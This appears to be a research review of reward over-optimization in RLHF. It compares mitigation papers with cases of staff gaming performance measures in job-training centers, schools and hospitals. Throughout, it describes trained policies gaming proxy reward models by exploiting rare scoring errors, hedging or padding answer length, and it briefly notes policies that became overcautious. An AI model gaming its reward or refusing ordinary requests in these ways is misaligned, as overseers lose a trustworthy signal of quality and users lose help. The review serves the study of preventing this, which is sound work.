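*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) models the region of answers familiar to the reward model and keeps the policy inside it, rather than close to the starting policy. Staying close to the starting policy helps only because its answers tend to resemble those the reward model was trained on. An answer can be far from what the starting policy would have written and still be of a kind that the reward model can judge. With this method, the gold score kept rising at KL divergences well beyond those at which the ordinary penalty failed, which fits the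 explanation that most of the fall in true quality comes from unfamiliar answers.

Both results rely on gold models, but they are better evidence of flattening than a smaller gap would be, because they show a higher gold score at the same distance or a safe range that extends further.

### Rare but enormous errors

A policy can game the proxy score even when its KL divergence is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) divides the proxy score into true quality plus an error and examines how often the error is very large. Extreme values quickly become almost impossible in a light-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, but remain possible at any scale in a heavy-tailed one, such as wealth. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

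If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. One answer in a million then has an error above 100, and those errors average 150. A policy that gives such an answer 1 percent of the time raises its average score by about 1.5 points, with a divergence of about 0.08 nats. If it instead gave answers with errors above 10,000, which average 15,000, it would need only one in 10,000 answers for the same gain. The divergence would fall below 0.002 nats, and nearly all of its answers would be no better than before.

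When errors have light tails, the distance penalty for this strategy is too large to make it worthwhile. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving 1 percent of answers an error above 100 would require a KL divergence of about 50 nats from the original model.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit. In the formula for the best policy, e^(r/β) splits into one factor for quality and another for error, because the score is the sum of the two. Since quality and error are independent, the policy favors higher quality just as it would without errors.

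They then examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1 percent of the time would have moved 13 nats to gain about 0.02 points. Both reward models therefore seem light-tailed, although a longer search might have found a higher-scoring string.

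Light tails alone cannot explain why policies overoptimize against such models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, but only answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors, and those errors are large. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the very highest scores nearly all go to mediocre answers with lucky errors. Stronger selection can never push average quality far above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

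These theorems show which policies exist, but not which ones training will find. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence than to find a policy with a huge score and almost no divergence. Capping the reward rules out that policy, but can cause new errors where extreme results matter. For example, a share-trading program would no longer have an incentive to avoid a huge loss.

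### Other ways to measure distance

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, with chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself minus one. An answer that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example above, moving to rarer and larger errors cut the KL divergence from 0.08 to below 0.002 but would raise the chi-squared divergence from about 100 to about 10,000.

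Chi-squared divergence also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true gain is at least

(1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

With r = 0.8, a policy that gains 0.9 on the proxy at a chi-squared divergence of 1 must gain at least 0.375 on the true reward. At a divergence of 4, the bound is negative, so the same proxy gain guarantees no gain on the true reward. To use the formula, a developer has to estimate r, which requires trustworthy scores for a sample of the starting policy's behavior.

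Their second proposal concerns tasks with many steps, where a policy can stay close to its starting point in each choice and still reach very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made similar choices, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalized differences in the situations the policy reached as well as in its choices. The results below are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

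| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on choices | Best penalty on situations reached | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on choices | not run |
| Glucose, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −2.65 |

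Training without a penalty ended in disaster, and every penalty prevented this. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, though, penalizing the policy's choices left it about as good as it had been before training. With a penalty on the situations it reached, the policy achieved 86 percent of the possible improvement for glucose, but only 21 percent for the pandemic.

For the language model, the chi-squared penalty scored 0.13 points higher than the KL penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The two kinds of distance are the same when the model gives a single answer, so the second proposal makes no difference there. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter once developers train models over long conversations or with tools. Each result also uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who cannot see the true reward could not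 choose the strength as well. It therefore helps that the newer penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths.

### Penalizing scores that may be wrong

Distance is only a rough sign that a score is unreliable. A developer can also try to estimate each score's reliability directly and penalize the doubtful ones, as the variance penalty does within an ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) do this with a single reward model in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*.

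A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Only the preference data determine the weights, so a weight is uncertain if few answers in the data tested it. For an answer with embedding e, the estimated uncertainty is

b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M adds up the embeddings in the preference data and b sets the scale. Suppose one number in the embedding records whether an answer contains a list, and another whether it contains a poem. If the data include 10,000 answers with lists and four with poems, the uncertainty is about b/100 for a list and b/2 for a poem. The formula resembles the margin of error in a survey, which shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked.

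In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, this uncertainty rose as the gap between the two models' scores widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less well, particularly for summaries.

Zhang and colleagues used the estimate in two methods. The simpler one subtracts a penalty from each answer's score. The other, AdvPO, finds the least favorable weights that are still plausible and trains the policy to do well under them. AdvPO also rewards the policy for beating a set of reference answers, so that caution does not stop it from improving. The researchers then trained reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labelers compare the resulting policies.

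| Comparison | Dialogue: win, tie, loss | Summaries: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer against ordinary PPO | 33.5, 39.5, 27.0% | 50, 20, 30% |
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31.0, 49.0, 20.0% | 75, 7, 18% |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5, 39.5, 25.0% | 55, 6, 39% |

Much of AdvPO's success with summaries came from the reference answers. Its lead over PPO fell from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO was given them too. A 16-point lead is still a useful gain from handling uncertainty, but in the gold-model test AdvPO also kept the policy at a small KL divergence. The experiment does not show whether AdvPO found better answers at that distance or mainly stopped the policy before ordinary training went wrong.

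Uncertain scores can also mislead by ranking answers that are equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both had won titles, and put Farah below a player who had not won. The paper's remedy is to score each answer four times while randomly switching off 2 percent of the model's internal connections. If the variation suggests that two scores are probably equivalent, the answers get the same reward, so switching between them does not raise the policy's reward.

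To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which 80 percent of the comparisons favored following instructions and 20 percent favored hedging words such as "possibly". With the raw scores, the policy learned to hedge constantly and got worse at following instructions. With the grouped scores, it hedged less and kept its accuracy. In a wider test with four existing reward models, three tasks and two strengths of KL penalty, grouping raised performance by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons. They report no significant losses in the other 14, but with only three runs each, even a large loss might not be statistically significant. In one case, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 51.6 to 33.4 percent because a single run failed. Grouping also made training take about 15 percent longer, and it may slow learning because it makes fewer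 distinctions between answers.

The people who judge answers may disagree as well. If three people rate one answer 8, 8 and 2 and another 6, 6 and 6, the averages are equal but the first average is less certain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward when annotators disagree or when several estimates of an action's long-term value differ. The abstract reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of gaming in comparisons with nine other methods. However, the tests used small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, and the three annotators were synthetic.

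Singha assumes that errors in the reward are larger where disagreement is greater. This assumption fails whenever annotators share a bias, a problem for any remedy that looks for disagreement. Real people can also disagree because they want different things. Discounting contested answers would then steer the policy towards bland ones, even if each person had rated the answers accurately by their own standards.

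### A claim that caution backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that a stronger penalty early in training can make gaming worse later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preference pairs, with the penalty strength β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. They then trained each version further against three small reward models and measured its accuracy on school mathematics problems. They defined damage as the total amount by which the proxy's relative gain exceeded the gain in accuracy. It rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as β increased.

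This is weak evidence. Three settings will fall in perfect order by chance one time in six, and the experiment covered a single task. The gap was, in the paper's words, "predominantly negative", which under its definition means the proxy had usually gained less than accuracy, but the damage figure counts only the moments when the gap was positive. At the lowest β, the gap swung to about minus three million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting score close to zero.

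The experiment does not isolate early caution either, because β also scaled the penalty in the second stage. Sahoo and colleagues attribute their result to a high β making the policy's answers less varied, but the proof in their appendix shows the opposite, and measured variety was almost identical in all three versions. A starting policy with less varied answers might still be easier to mislead. Testing that would require more values of β, several runs of each, and the same second-stage penalty in every run.

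### What restraint costs

The main drawback of weaker incentives for an organization is that staff may put in less effort. England's star ratings encouraged gaming but also seem to have shortened waiting times. With weaker targets, hospitals might have cancelled fewer follow-up eye appointments, but more patients would probably have been left waiting. A manager should therefore cut a bonus most where the neglected work is most valuable and where staff would do the measured work reasonably well without it.

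A penalty limits how much a policy improves in training, whereas a weaker bonus can reduce employees' effort. Coste and colleagues saw this loss of improvement with single reward models, and in the glucose simulation the ordinary penalty eliminated the whole benefit of training. That leaves roughly the starting policy, with whatever faults it had, just as an office that drops its bonus is left with the work its staff do for a salary.

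A developer can measure this drawback by training several policies from the same starting point with different penalties and having people compare their answers. A manager can try different bonuses in different offices, but the staff and the claims will also differ, and people who learned to split claims under a large bonus may keep doing so under a small one.

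## Changing or concealing the indicators

Staff learn how a measure works by working under it, and a manager can try to make that knowledge less useful. If caseworkers in the benefits office have learned to split claims, the manager can stop paying for closures and pay for something else. If the manager tests staff on sample claims, each test can cover the same subject with claims in an unfamiliar form. The manager can also announce that closures and correct decisions will both count, without saying until the end of the year which will count for more.

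All three practices leave people unsure how they will be measured, but the kind of evidence on each differs. US job training programs have a long record of replacing measures, and school tests show what happens when the questions change but the format does not. The case for uncertain weights is mainly mathematical.

### Replacing a measure that staff have learned to game

Courty and Marschke (2003) traced about 20 years of revisions to one federal program's performance measures in *Making Government Accountable*. Under a 1982 law, more than 620 local centers trained poor Americans for work. The US Department of Labor judged the centers on a few measures and gave modest budget increases to those that beat their targets.

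The training was meant to raise trainees' earnings. Nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without it, and a trial with a control group at just 16 centers took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate. The department therefore used a quicker proxy, the share of trainees who had a job on the day their center closed their case.

The centers had some choice over that day. Under an earlier program, which tried out such measures without tying money to them, some centers had kept trainees enrolled for two or three years after last seeing them, so these failures stayed out of the figures. The department responded by requiring centers to close a case after 90 days without training.

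Centers then used the 90 days to raise their reported employment rates. They typically closed a case on the last day of training if the trainee had a job, on her first day of work if she found a job within 90 days, and on the 90th day if she did not. The reported rates would have been 20 percent lower if centers had been required to report on the last day of training.

Some of that delay could have been honest, since finding work takes time, but how centers timed closures at the end of the year is harder to excuse. Suppose a center with a target of 64 percent has closed 100 cases, 70 of them with jobs, and still has ten jobless trainees on its books. Closing those ten cases now would lower its rate to 63.6 percent and it would lose the award, so it waits for the new year. If 75 of the 100 had jobs, it could close all ten cases and still pass, and if only 50 did, it would fail anyway. In both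 of these situations, closing the ten cases now keeps them out of next year's figures. Real centers followed this pattern, closing jobless cases sooner when they were far above or far below the target.

The centers that did the most to manage the dates had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke infer that this took resources away from training, although badly run centers may simply have gamed more.

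In 1990 the department switched to measures of employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. Government investigators had found that the old measures favored quick job placement over lasting skills. The department also dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed in work. Each center's budget was fixed, so a center could improve that figure only by placing more people, which encouraged the same quick placements.

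Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at some of the centers in 1994. Nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question said that staff now kept track of trainees until the three-month date. Some centers offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, or pressed employers to keep a trainee until then. One phoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 and offered those without work more help finding a job. All the managers said they stopped after the third month.

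This is evidence that the change reduced some gaming but also led to new gaming. Centers could no longer hide a failure for years, and a three-month record is harder to manipulate than a single day's. Some of the extra help may also have kept people in work for longer. But stopping all contact at three months suggests that many centers had moved their attention to the new date. The survey was small and relied on managers' recollections, and Courty and Marschke do not compare earnings gains before and after the change, so it is unclear whether trainees were better off.

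The next major revision came in 2000, under a 1998 law. The department extended the measurement period to six months, surveyed trainees and employers, and compared earnings before and after training. The comparison gave centers less reason to pick applicants who would have found good jobs anyway. But people often enroll just after their earnings have dropped, and many would recover without training, so a center could still look effective by enrolling people right after a drop.

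Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random date within a long window. As with an unannounced inspection, a center would not know which day to prepare for.

Courty and Marschke interpret the revisions as trial and error, in which the department discovered each form of gaming and then changed the rules. They acknowledge that politics may have contributed, since firms selling classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure. In a later chapter, they warn that earlier studies, including one of their own, relied only on federal guidelines and may have misrepresented the incentives that centers faced.

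Slow revision is another weakness. The measures introduced in 1990 stayed largely unchanged for ten years, which gave centers plenty of time to learn them. Replacing measures can keep gaming down only if the designer notices new tricks quickly, and the same applies to replacing a reward model.

### Why a measure stops separating good work from bad

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that has always tracked the goal well becomes less reliable once it is rewarded, so designers cannot prevent gaming by choosing a measure with a good record. In *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, Marschke and Courty model designers who discover gaming only over time, and predict that a measure's correlation with the true goal will change after the measure comes into use.

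The correlation between indicators and performance can also weaken without gaming. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (Van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) calls a weak correlation between the two a "performance paradox". It draws on a 1994 article by Meyer and Gupta, which gives four reasons why indicators become less useful over time.

| Process | What would happen in the benefits office |
|---|---|
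| Positive learning | Everybody gets better at closing files, so the counts are all high |
| Perverse learning | Staff learn to raise the count without settling more claims |
| Selection | Slow caseworkers leave and faster ones replace them |
| Suppression | Staff still differ, but managers ignore the differences |

Only perverse learning is gaming. Positive learning and selection can make an indicator look useless by improving the work. Suppose the number of cases closed equals true performance plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If true performance has a variance of 4, its correlation with the number of cases closed is √(4/5), or 0.89. If the weakest caseworkers improve, without any gaming, until the variance of true performance is 0.25, the correlation falls to √(0.25/1.25), or 0.45.

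A manager who dropped the measure at that point might lose the improvement. Rechecking some files from the caseworkers with the highest counts would help tell the causes apart. If the decisions are sound, the manager could keep the count as a minimum standard and use something else to compare staff.

Van Thiel and Leeuw use the British National Health Service as an example of perverse learning. The service set a two-year limit on waits for an operation. The official wait began only after the first hospital consultation, so hospitals postponed consultations. Reported waits fell, but patients waited just as long overall.

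They also give an example in which a measure made good work look bad. The share of crimes solved by Dutch police fell while the police were arresting more offenders and courts were punishing more of them. This happened because more offenders were committing crimes such as vandalism in groups, so there were fewer crimes per offender, and because the measure gave violent crimes no more weight than minor ones. The researchers who studied these figures concluded that the indicator needed replacing, even though the police had not gamed it.

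### New questions in a familiar format

In the 1990s, Texas schools had strong reasons to raise scores on the state's tests, because pupils had to pass them to graduate from high school and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. The state published its old questions, and the new ones it wrote each year closely resembled the previous year's in content and format.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on Texas's state tests with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to samples of pupils. No rewards depended on the federal test, and outsiders gave it rather than the pupils' own teachers. It also covered more material, because each pupil answered only some of the questions.

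Gains are given in standard deviations so that results from different tests can be compared. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the ethnic group. On the federal test, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, and scores rose across the country too. Fourth-grade mathematics was a partial exception. From 1992 to 1996, Texas scores on the federal test rose by 0.25 to 0.43, clearly more than in the nation as a whole, but the gains on the state test were much larger.

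The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between black and white pupils. The gap widened slowly on the federal test but shrank on the state test, until it was about half the size of the federal one. Klein and colleagues say they do not know why the tests differed so much. They think it plausible that many schools spent a lot of time on narrow preparation for the state test, and that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have done this more than others. Some schools hired outside contractors to help.

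Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests generally did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. Their correlations with the state tests ranged from −0.07 to 0.21, so a school's state results barely predicted how it would do on the other tests. For individual pupils, the correlations were more normal, between 0.42 and 0.53. The schools were all in one part of Texas and were not a representative sample, so Klein and colleagues do not generalize from them. They suggest regular "audit testing", using an outside test to check gains on the rewarded one.

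The comparison has other limits. The two tests did not cover exactly the same skills, so a larger gain on the state test could partly reflect better teaching of the state's curriculum. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing is at stake, but this would distort the trend only if their effort changed over time. A ceiling on the state test may have hidden some gains by the best pupils, which would make the true discrepancy larger.

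Viadero (2000) reported that another study from RAND, the research organization where Klein and colleagues worked, singled out Texas for above-average gains on the federal test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* described this study and Klein and colleagues' as directly in conflict, but the studies addressed different questions with different methods. Texas could have made real progress relative to other states while its own test greatly exaggerated that progress.

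Klein and colleagues cite earlier work by Koretz and others that also found distorted scores and narrower teaching under high-stakes tests. The Texas results suggest that replacing individual questions does not prevent these problems if teachers can still predict the format.

### Paying by rank so that the test can change

Test designers repeat a format because they usually need some questions to appear in both this year's test and last year's to put the scores on the same scale. Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, point out that this encourages teachers to coach pupils on anything they expect to see again. They cite schools where teachers stopped asking pupils to write their own texts and had them find mistakes in prepared passages. Some teachers in Arizona set only mathematics story problems that matched the format of one standard test.

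Their solution is to pay teachers by their pupils' ranks, which need no common scale from year to year. At the start of the year, the authority groups each pupil with others who have the same prior achievement and learn in similar classes. At the end of the year, they all take the same test, which can be completely different from last year's. Each pupil's score is the fraction of the comparison group who did worse, and the teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of these scores.

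At £200 per unit, a teacher with 25 pupils would receive £2,500 if each pupil beat half of their comparison group, and £3,000 if each beat 60 percent. A harder test would not change either figure, since it would be harder for everybody.

The authority still has to set the size of the bonus. Suppose one more hour of class teaching is worth R to each pupil and raises a pupil's chance of beating a matched pupil by h. A bonus of R/h for each win then gives the teacher an expected gain of R per pupil for teaching the extra hour, which equals the hour's value. If R is £2 and h is 1 percentage point, the bonus is £200. The authority could estimate h by giving a random sample of pupils extra lessons and measuring how much more often they won.

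Barlevy and Neal prove that if luck has enough influence on scores, there is an equilibrium in which all teachers divide their effort in the best way for society. If luck hardly mattered, a little extra teaching would almost guarantee a win, so the prize would be small. A teacher might then do better by giving up the prize and saving the effort. Comparing each teacher with many others also avoids some of the problems of a contest between two teachers, who could agree to make little effort or lobby for weak opponents.

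Ranks cannot show whether pupils as a whole are learning more, because the average pupil always ranks above half of the others. Barlevy and Neal therefore propose tracking progress with a separate test that has no rewards attached, so its format can stay the same. Their scheme does not prevent outright cheating, and it does not reward skills that the rewarded test leaves out, such as curiosity.

*Pay by Design* reports a randomized trial of teacher pay formulas in 216 schools in western China. Teachers paid by percentile outperformed those paid by their class's average score or average gain. The improvement extended to pupils at all levels of achievement, and the paper also reports meaningful changes in how intensively teachers taught. The trial supports paying by rank within matched groups, but it compares ways of turning scores into pay, so it does not show how much coaching an unfamiliar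 test would prevent.

### Leaving the weights to a coin toss

A manager can keep the same indicators every year and still leave staff uncertain about which will matter most. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Ederer and colleagues work out when such uncertainty does more good than harm.

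Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office have two tasks, closing files and checking decisions. Each caseworker finds one task more tiring than the other, but only the caseworker knows which. A unit of the more tiring task is λ times as tiring as a unit of the other. The manager wants a balance, so an extra unit of whichever task a caseworker does less of is worth δ times as much to the manager as an extra unit of the other.

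If the manager pays the same rate for both tasks, each caseworker does only the one she prefers. Paying λ times as much for the disliked task would make her willing to do both, but the manager doesn't know which task that is. Letting staff choose between two contracts doesn't work either. A caseworker who likes closing files would pick the contract that pays more for closing them, which the manager meant for colleagues who dislike that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of contracts with known, fixed rates can get both kinds of caseworker to do both tasks.

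Suppose the manager announces that a coin toss at the end of the year will decide which task earns £10 a unit and which earns nothing. A caseworker who has closed 30 files and checked 10 will receive either £300 or £100, an average of £200. If she does 20 of each, she receives £200 for certain. Balancing the tasks takes a little more effort but protects her from the lower payment.

The exact balance depends on how much she dislikes risk. An extra check pays off only if the coin selects checking, which is when she would otherwise be poorer and would value the money more. Let g be the difference between her output on the two tasks, β the rate of pay and r her aversion to risk. In the model, extra money is worth e^(rβg) times as much to her after the bad toss as after the good one. She adds checks until this ratio equals λ, the relative effort that checking takes, which gives

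g = (log λ)/(rβ).

Doubling the caseworker's aversion to risk therefore halves the imbalance. A caseworker who doesn't mind risk has no reason to balance her effort. This matters for trained policies, which need not dislike risk. The manager can also pay a lower rate, kβ, for the losing task instead of nothing, which reduces the risk but weakens the reason to balance. Once k reaches 1/λ, the caseworker returns to doing only the task she prefers.

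The coin toss adds two kinds of risk to a caseworker's pay, and the manager has to raise basic pay to compensate for both. The first is the outcome of the toss, which affects her pay only to the extent that her output remains unbalanced between the two tasks. The second is measurement error. If each count has an independent error with a standard deviation of four units, paying £5 per unit for both tasks gives her pay a standard deviation of £28, because the errors partly cancel. Paying £10 per unit for only one task raises it to £40.

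The table below applies the model's formulas to three invented cases. In all three, the neglected task is worth three times as much as the other at the margin (δ = 3), and measurement errors are independent. Risk aversion r is 4 or 1, and the size of the errors is adjusted so that they cost the same when the rates are known. Each row is scaled so that 100 is what the manager could gain by knowing every caseworker's preference.

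| Caseworkers | Best contracts with known rates | Best coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Slight preference (λ = 1.2), strong dislike of risk (r = 4) | 52 | 71 |
| Slight preference (λ = 1.2), weaker dislike of risk (r = 1) | 52 | 42 |
| Strong preference (λ = 2), strong dislike of risk (r = 4) | 73 | 19 |

The coin toss is the best choice in the first row because staff need little persuasion to balance their work. Less risk-averse staff respond less to the uncertainty, and staff with strong preferences need so much uncertainty that compensating them for it costs more than the balance is worth. Ederer and colleagues show that the coin toss also does better when measurement errors are small or highly correlated, since spreading pay over both tasks then does little to protect staff from those errors. It is never the best choice if the manager already knows what each caseworker prefers, or if δ is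 no larger than λ, because balanced work is then not worth the extra effort.

The magazine *U.S. News* ranked law schools with a published formula, which encouraged gaming. The formula gave selectivity in admissions a weight of 25 percent, for example. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signaled that it would no longer fully disclose its methods.

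Uncertain weights would probably discourage a school from neglecting teaching to concentrate on one statistic. They would do less to prevent tricks that take little effort. Hiring a few graduates for a month still raises a school's expected rank as long as employment is likely to count for something, and a school that can inflate every statistic need not choose among them. In the model, staff do real work on both tasks and cannot falsify either count. Its results, including the simulations, therefore support concealment as a remedy for neglected work, but they are not field evidence that concealment reduces gaming.

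### What change and secrecy cost

Changing an indicator makes it harder to compare results from before and after the change. If 65 percent of a job-training center's trainees had jobs when their cases closed, and a new measure taken three months after closure shows 60 percent, the center has not necessarily got worse. A manager can link the old and new indicators by recording both for a year, but a fall in the old one after its reward ends is hard to interpret, because staff may have stopped inflating it or stopped doing the honest work behind it. A separate test without rewards avoids this problem, although it costs money and may not interest the people taking it.

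Staff also spend time learning new rules. After 1990, the training centers had to track trainees for three more months, and some of the staff time this took could have gone into training. Frequent changes reduce the benefit of gaming, because each trick works for a shorter period, but they also reduce the benefit of learning a better way to do the job. A caseworker has little reason to master a difficult kind of claim if the manager may stop counting it next year.

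Uncertain weights can produce unequal pay for equal work. If one caseworker closes 30 files and checks 10, and another closes 10 and checks 30, a coin toss determines which of them gets £300 and which gets £100. Higher basic pay compensates for this risk on average but not for the result in a particular year, and a hospital manager could lose their job over a single bad rating. Rewarding teams over several draws would even out the luck, but it would also weaken the incentive to balance closing and checking files, because that incentive comes from the risk.

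The benefits office could publish both pay formulas and toss the coin in the open, as with a public audit lottery. If the manager keeps the formulas secret, a caseworker who receives a low rating cannot check the calculation or learn what to improve.

Ederer and colleagues also consider letting the manager choose between the two published formulas after seeing the results. A manager who wants to save money will pick the formula that pays less, which is the one that gives more weight to the task the caseworker neglected. In the model, this gets staff to balance their work better than the coin does and exposes them to less risk. It depends on staff expecting the manager to choose on cost alone. If they suspect the manager will choose whichever formula suits a favorite, they have more reason to please the manager than to balance their work.

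## Fresh labels and retraining of the reward model

A manager who drops a gamed indicator has to find a different one, whereas a developer can repair a reward model. People compare answers from the current policy, and the developer retrains the model on their choices. The comparisons add outside information, which the developer needs because reward models that agree may share an error.

### Checking the proxy and repairing it

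New labels can show that the reward model has failed, or they can help to retrain it. To check the reward model, a developer needs labels on a random sample of what the policy now writes. Suppose people compare this week's policy with last week's on 200 random prompts. The reward model predicts that the new policy will win 75 percent of the time, but people prefer it only 45 percent of the time. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the new policy may be no worse than the old one, but the reward model has clearly failed to predict people's choices.

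For retraining, random sampling can waste labels on answers that the reward model already scores correctly. A developer may do better to pick answers that the model is likely to score wrongly, but those labels don't measure the policy's average quality. The developer also has to keep some labels out of training, because a retrained reward model will look accurate on comparisons it was trained on.

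Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used labels for both purposes. To check the proxy, they saved copies of the policy at several points in training and had crowdworkers compare the copies' answers. They also tried a check that needs no new labels. They split their existing comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. At first both models gave the policy similar scores, but later the model it hadn't been trained against scored it lower. This check catches a policy that exploits quirks of one reward model but, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, it can miss mistakes that both models make.

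### One round of retraining

A round of retraining has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer trains a new reward model on these choices, usually together with the old ones.
4. The developer trains the policy against the new reward model.

Suppose the original comparisons involved answers of 100 to 200 words, and people usually preferred the longer one. The reward model learned to add one point per 100 words. The data had no answers over 200 words that could have corrected this, so the policy now writes 600 words. A 600-word answer scores four points more than a 200-word one, which corresponds to a predicted 98 percent chance that people will choose it. When people see such pairs, they choose the longer answer only 30 percent of the time.

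Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 30 percent chance of the long answer being chosen corresponds to a score difference of −0.85, so retraining has to move the long answer from four points above the short one to 0.85 points below it. The new labels push strongly in that direction because, under the old scores, each choice of the short answer adds about 4.0 to the training loss, while each choice of the long answer adds only 0.02.

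The new labels correct this error because they cover the kind of answers the policy now produces. Thousands of extra labels on answers of 100 to 200 words would not have corrected it. Once extra length no longer raises the reward, the policy may start to exploit a different flaw in the reward model, which the next round of labels can address.

The two answers in a pair also have to differ in the feature being judged. If both have 600 words, a developer can't learn from people's choice between them whether 600 words is too many. The developer can avoid this by pairing answers from different policies or from different stages of training.

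### Early practice

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic called their version of this procedure iterated online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They had found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, and they blamed a shortage of data on very good answers. So they trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its answers, added these to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. They worried that training would make a policy's answers, and therefore the new labels, less varied, so they collected answers from several versions of the policy at once.

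Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to earlier ones. But it was trained with about 20 percent more data and better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the original data, and another using the same number divided equally between the original data, best-of-n answers and answers from the retrained policies. The settings were otherwise identical, and crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. This is good evidence that the source of the labels matters as well as their number, although it does not separate the effect of the retrained policies' answers from that of the best-of-n answers.

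Predicting people's preferences also became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with people on 74 percent of comparisons from the original data, 70 percent of those between best-of-n answers and 67 percent of those between answers from the retrained policies. Even after retraining, the reward model's scores did not correctly predict how strongly crowdworkers would prefer the policy.

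An earlier problem in the same project shows that it also matters what crowdworkers are asked to label. Many policies had become overcautious in response to any sensitive question, for instance recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply would look like. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer in future.

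### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how overoptimization changes from one round to the next, which Bai and colleagues did not do. It extended the gold-model experiment to four rounds. In each round, the current policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Each round of policy training took 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly every version of the experiment used eight random seeds.

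Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the procedure.

| Decision in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to train the reward model on | Newest 1,000; a mixed sample of constant size; all so far | All labels worked best |
| Which reward to use | Newest reward model; mean or minimum of all so far; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
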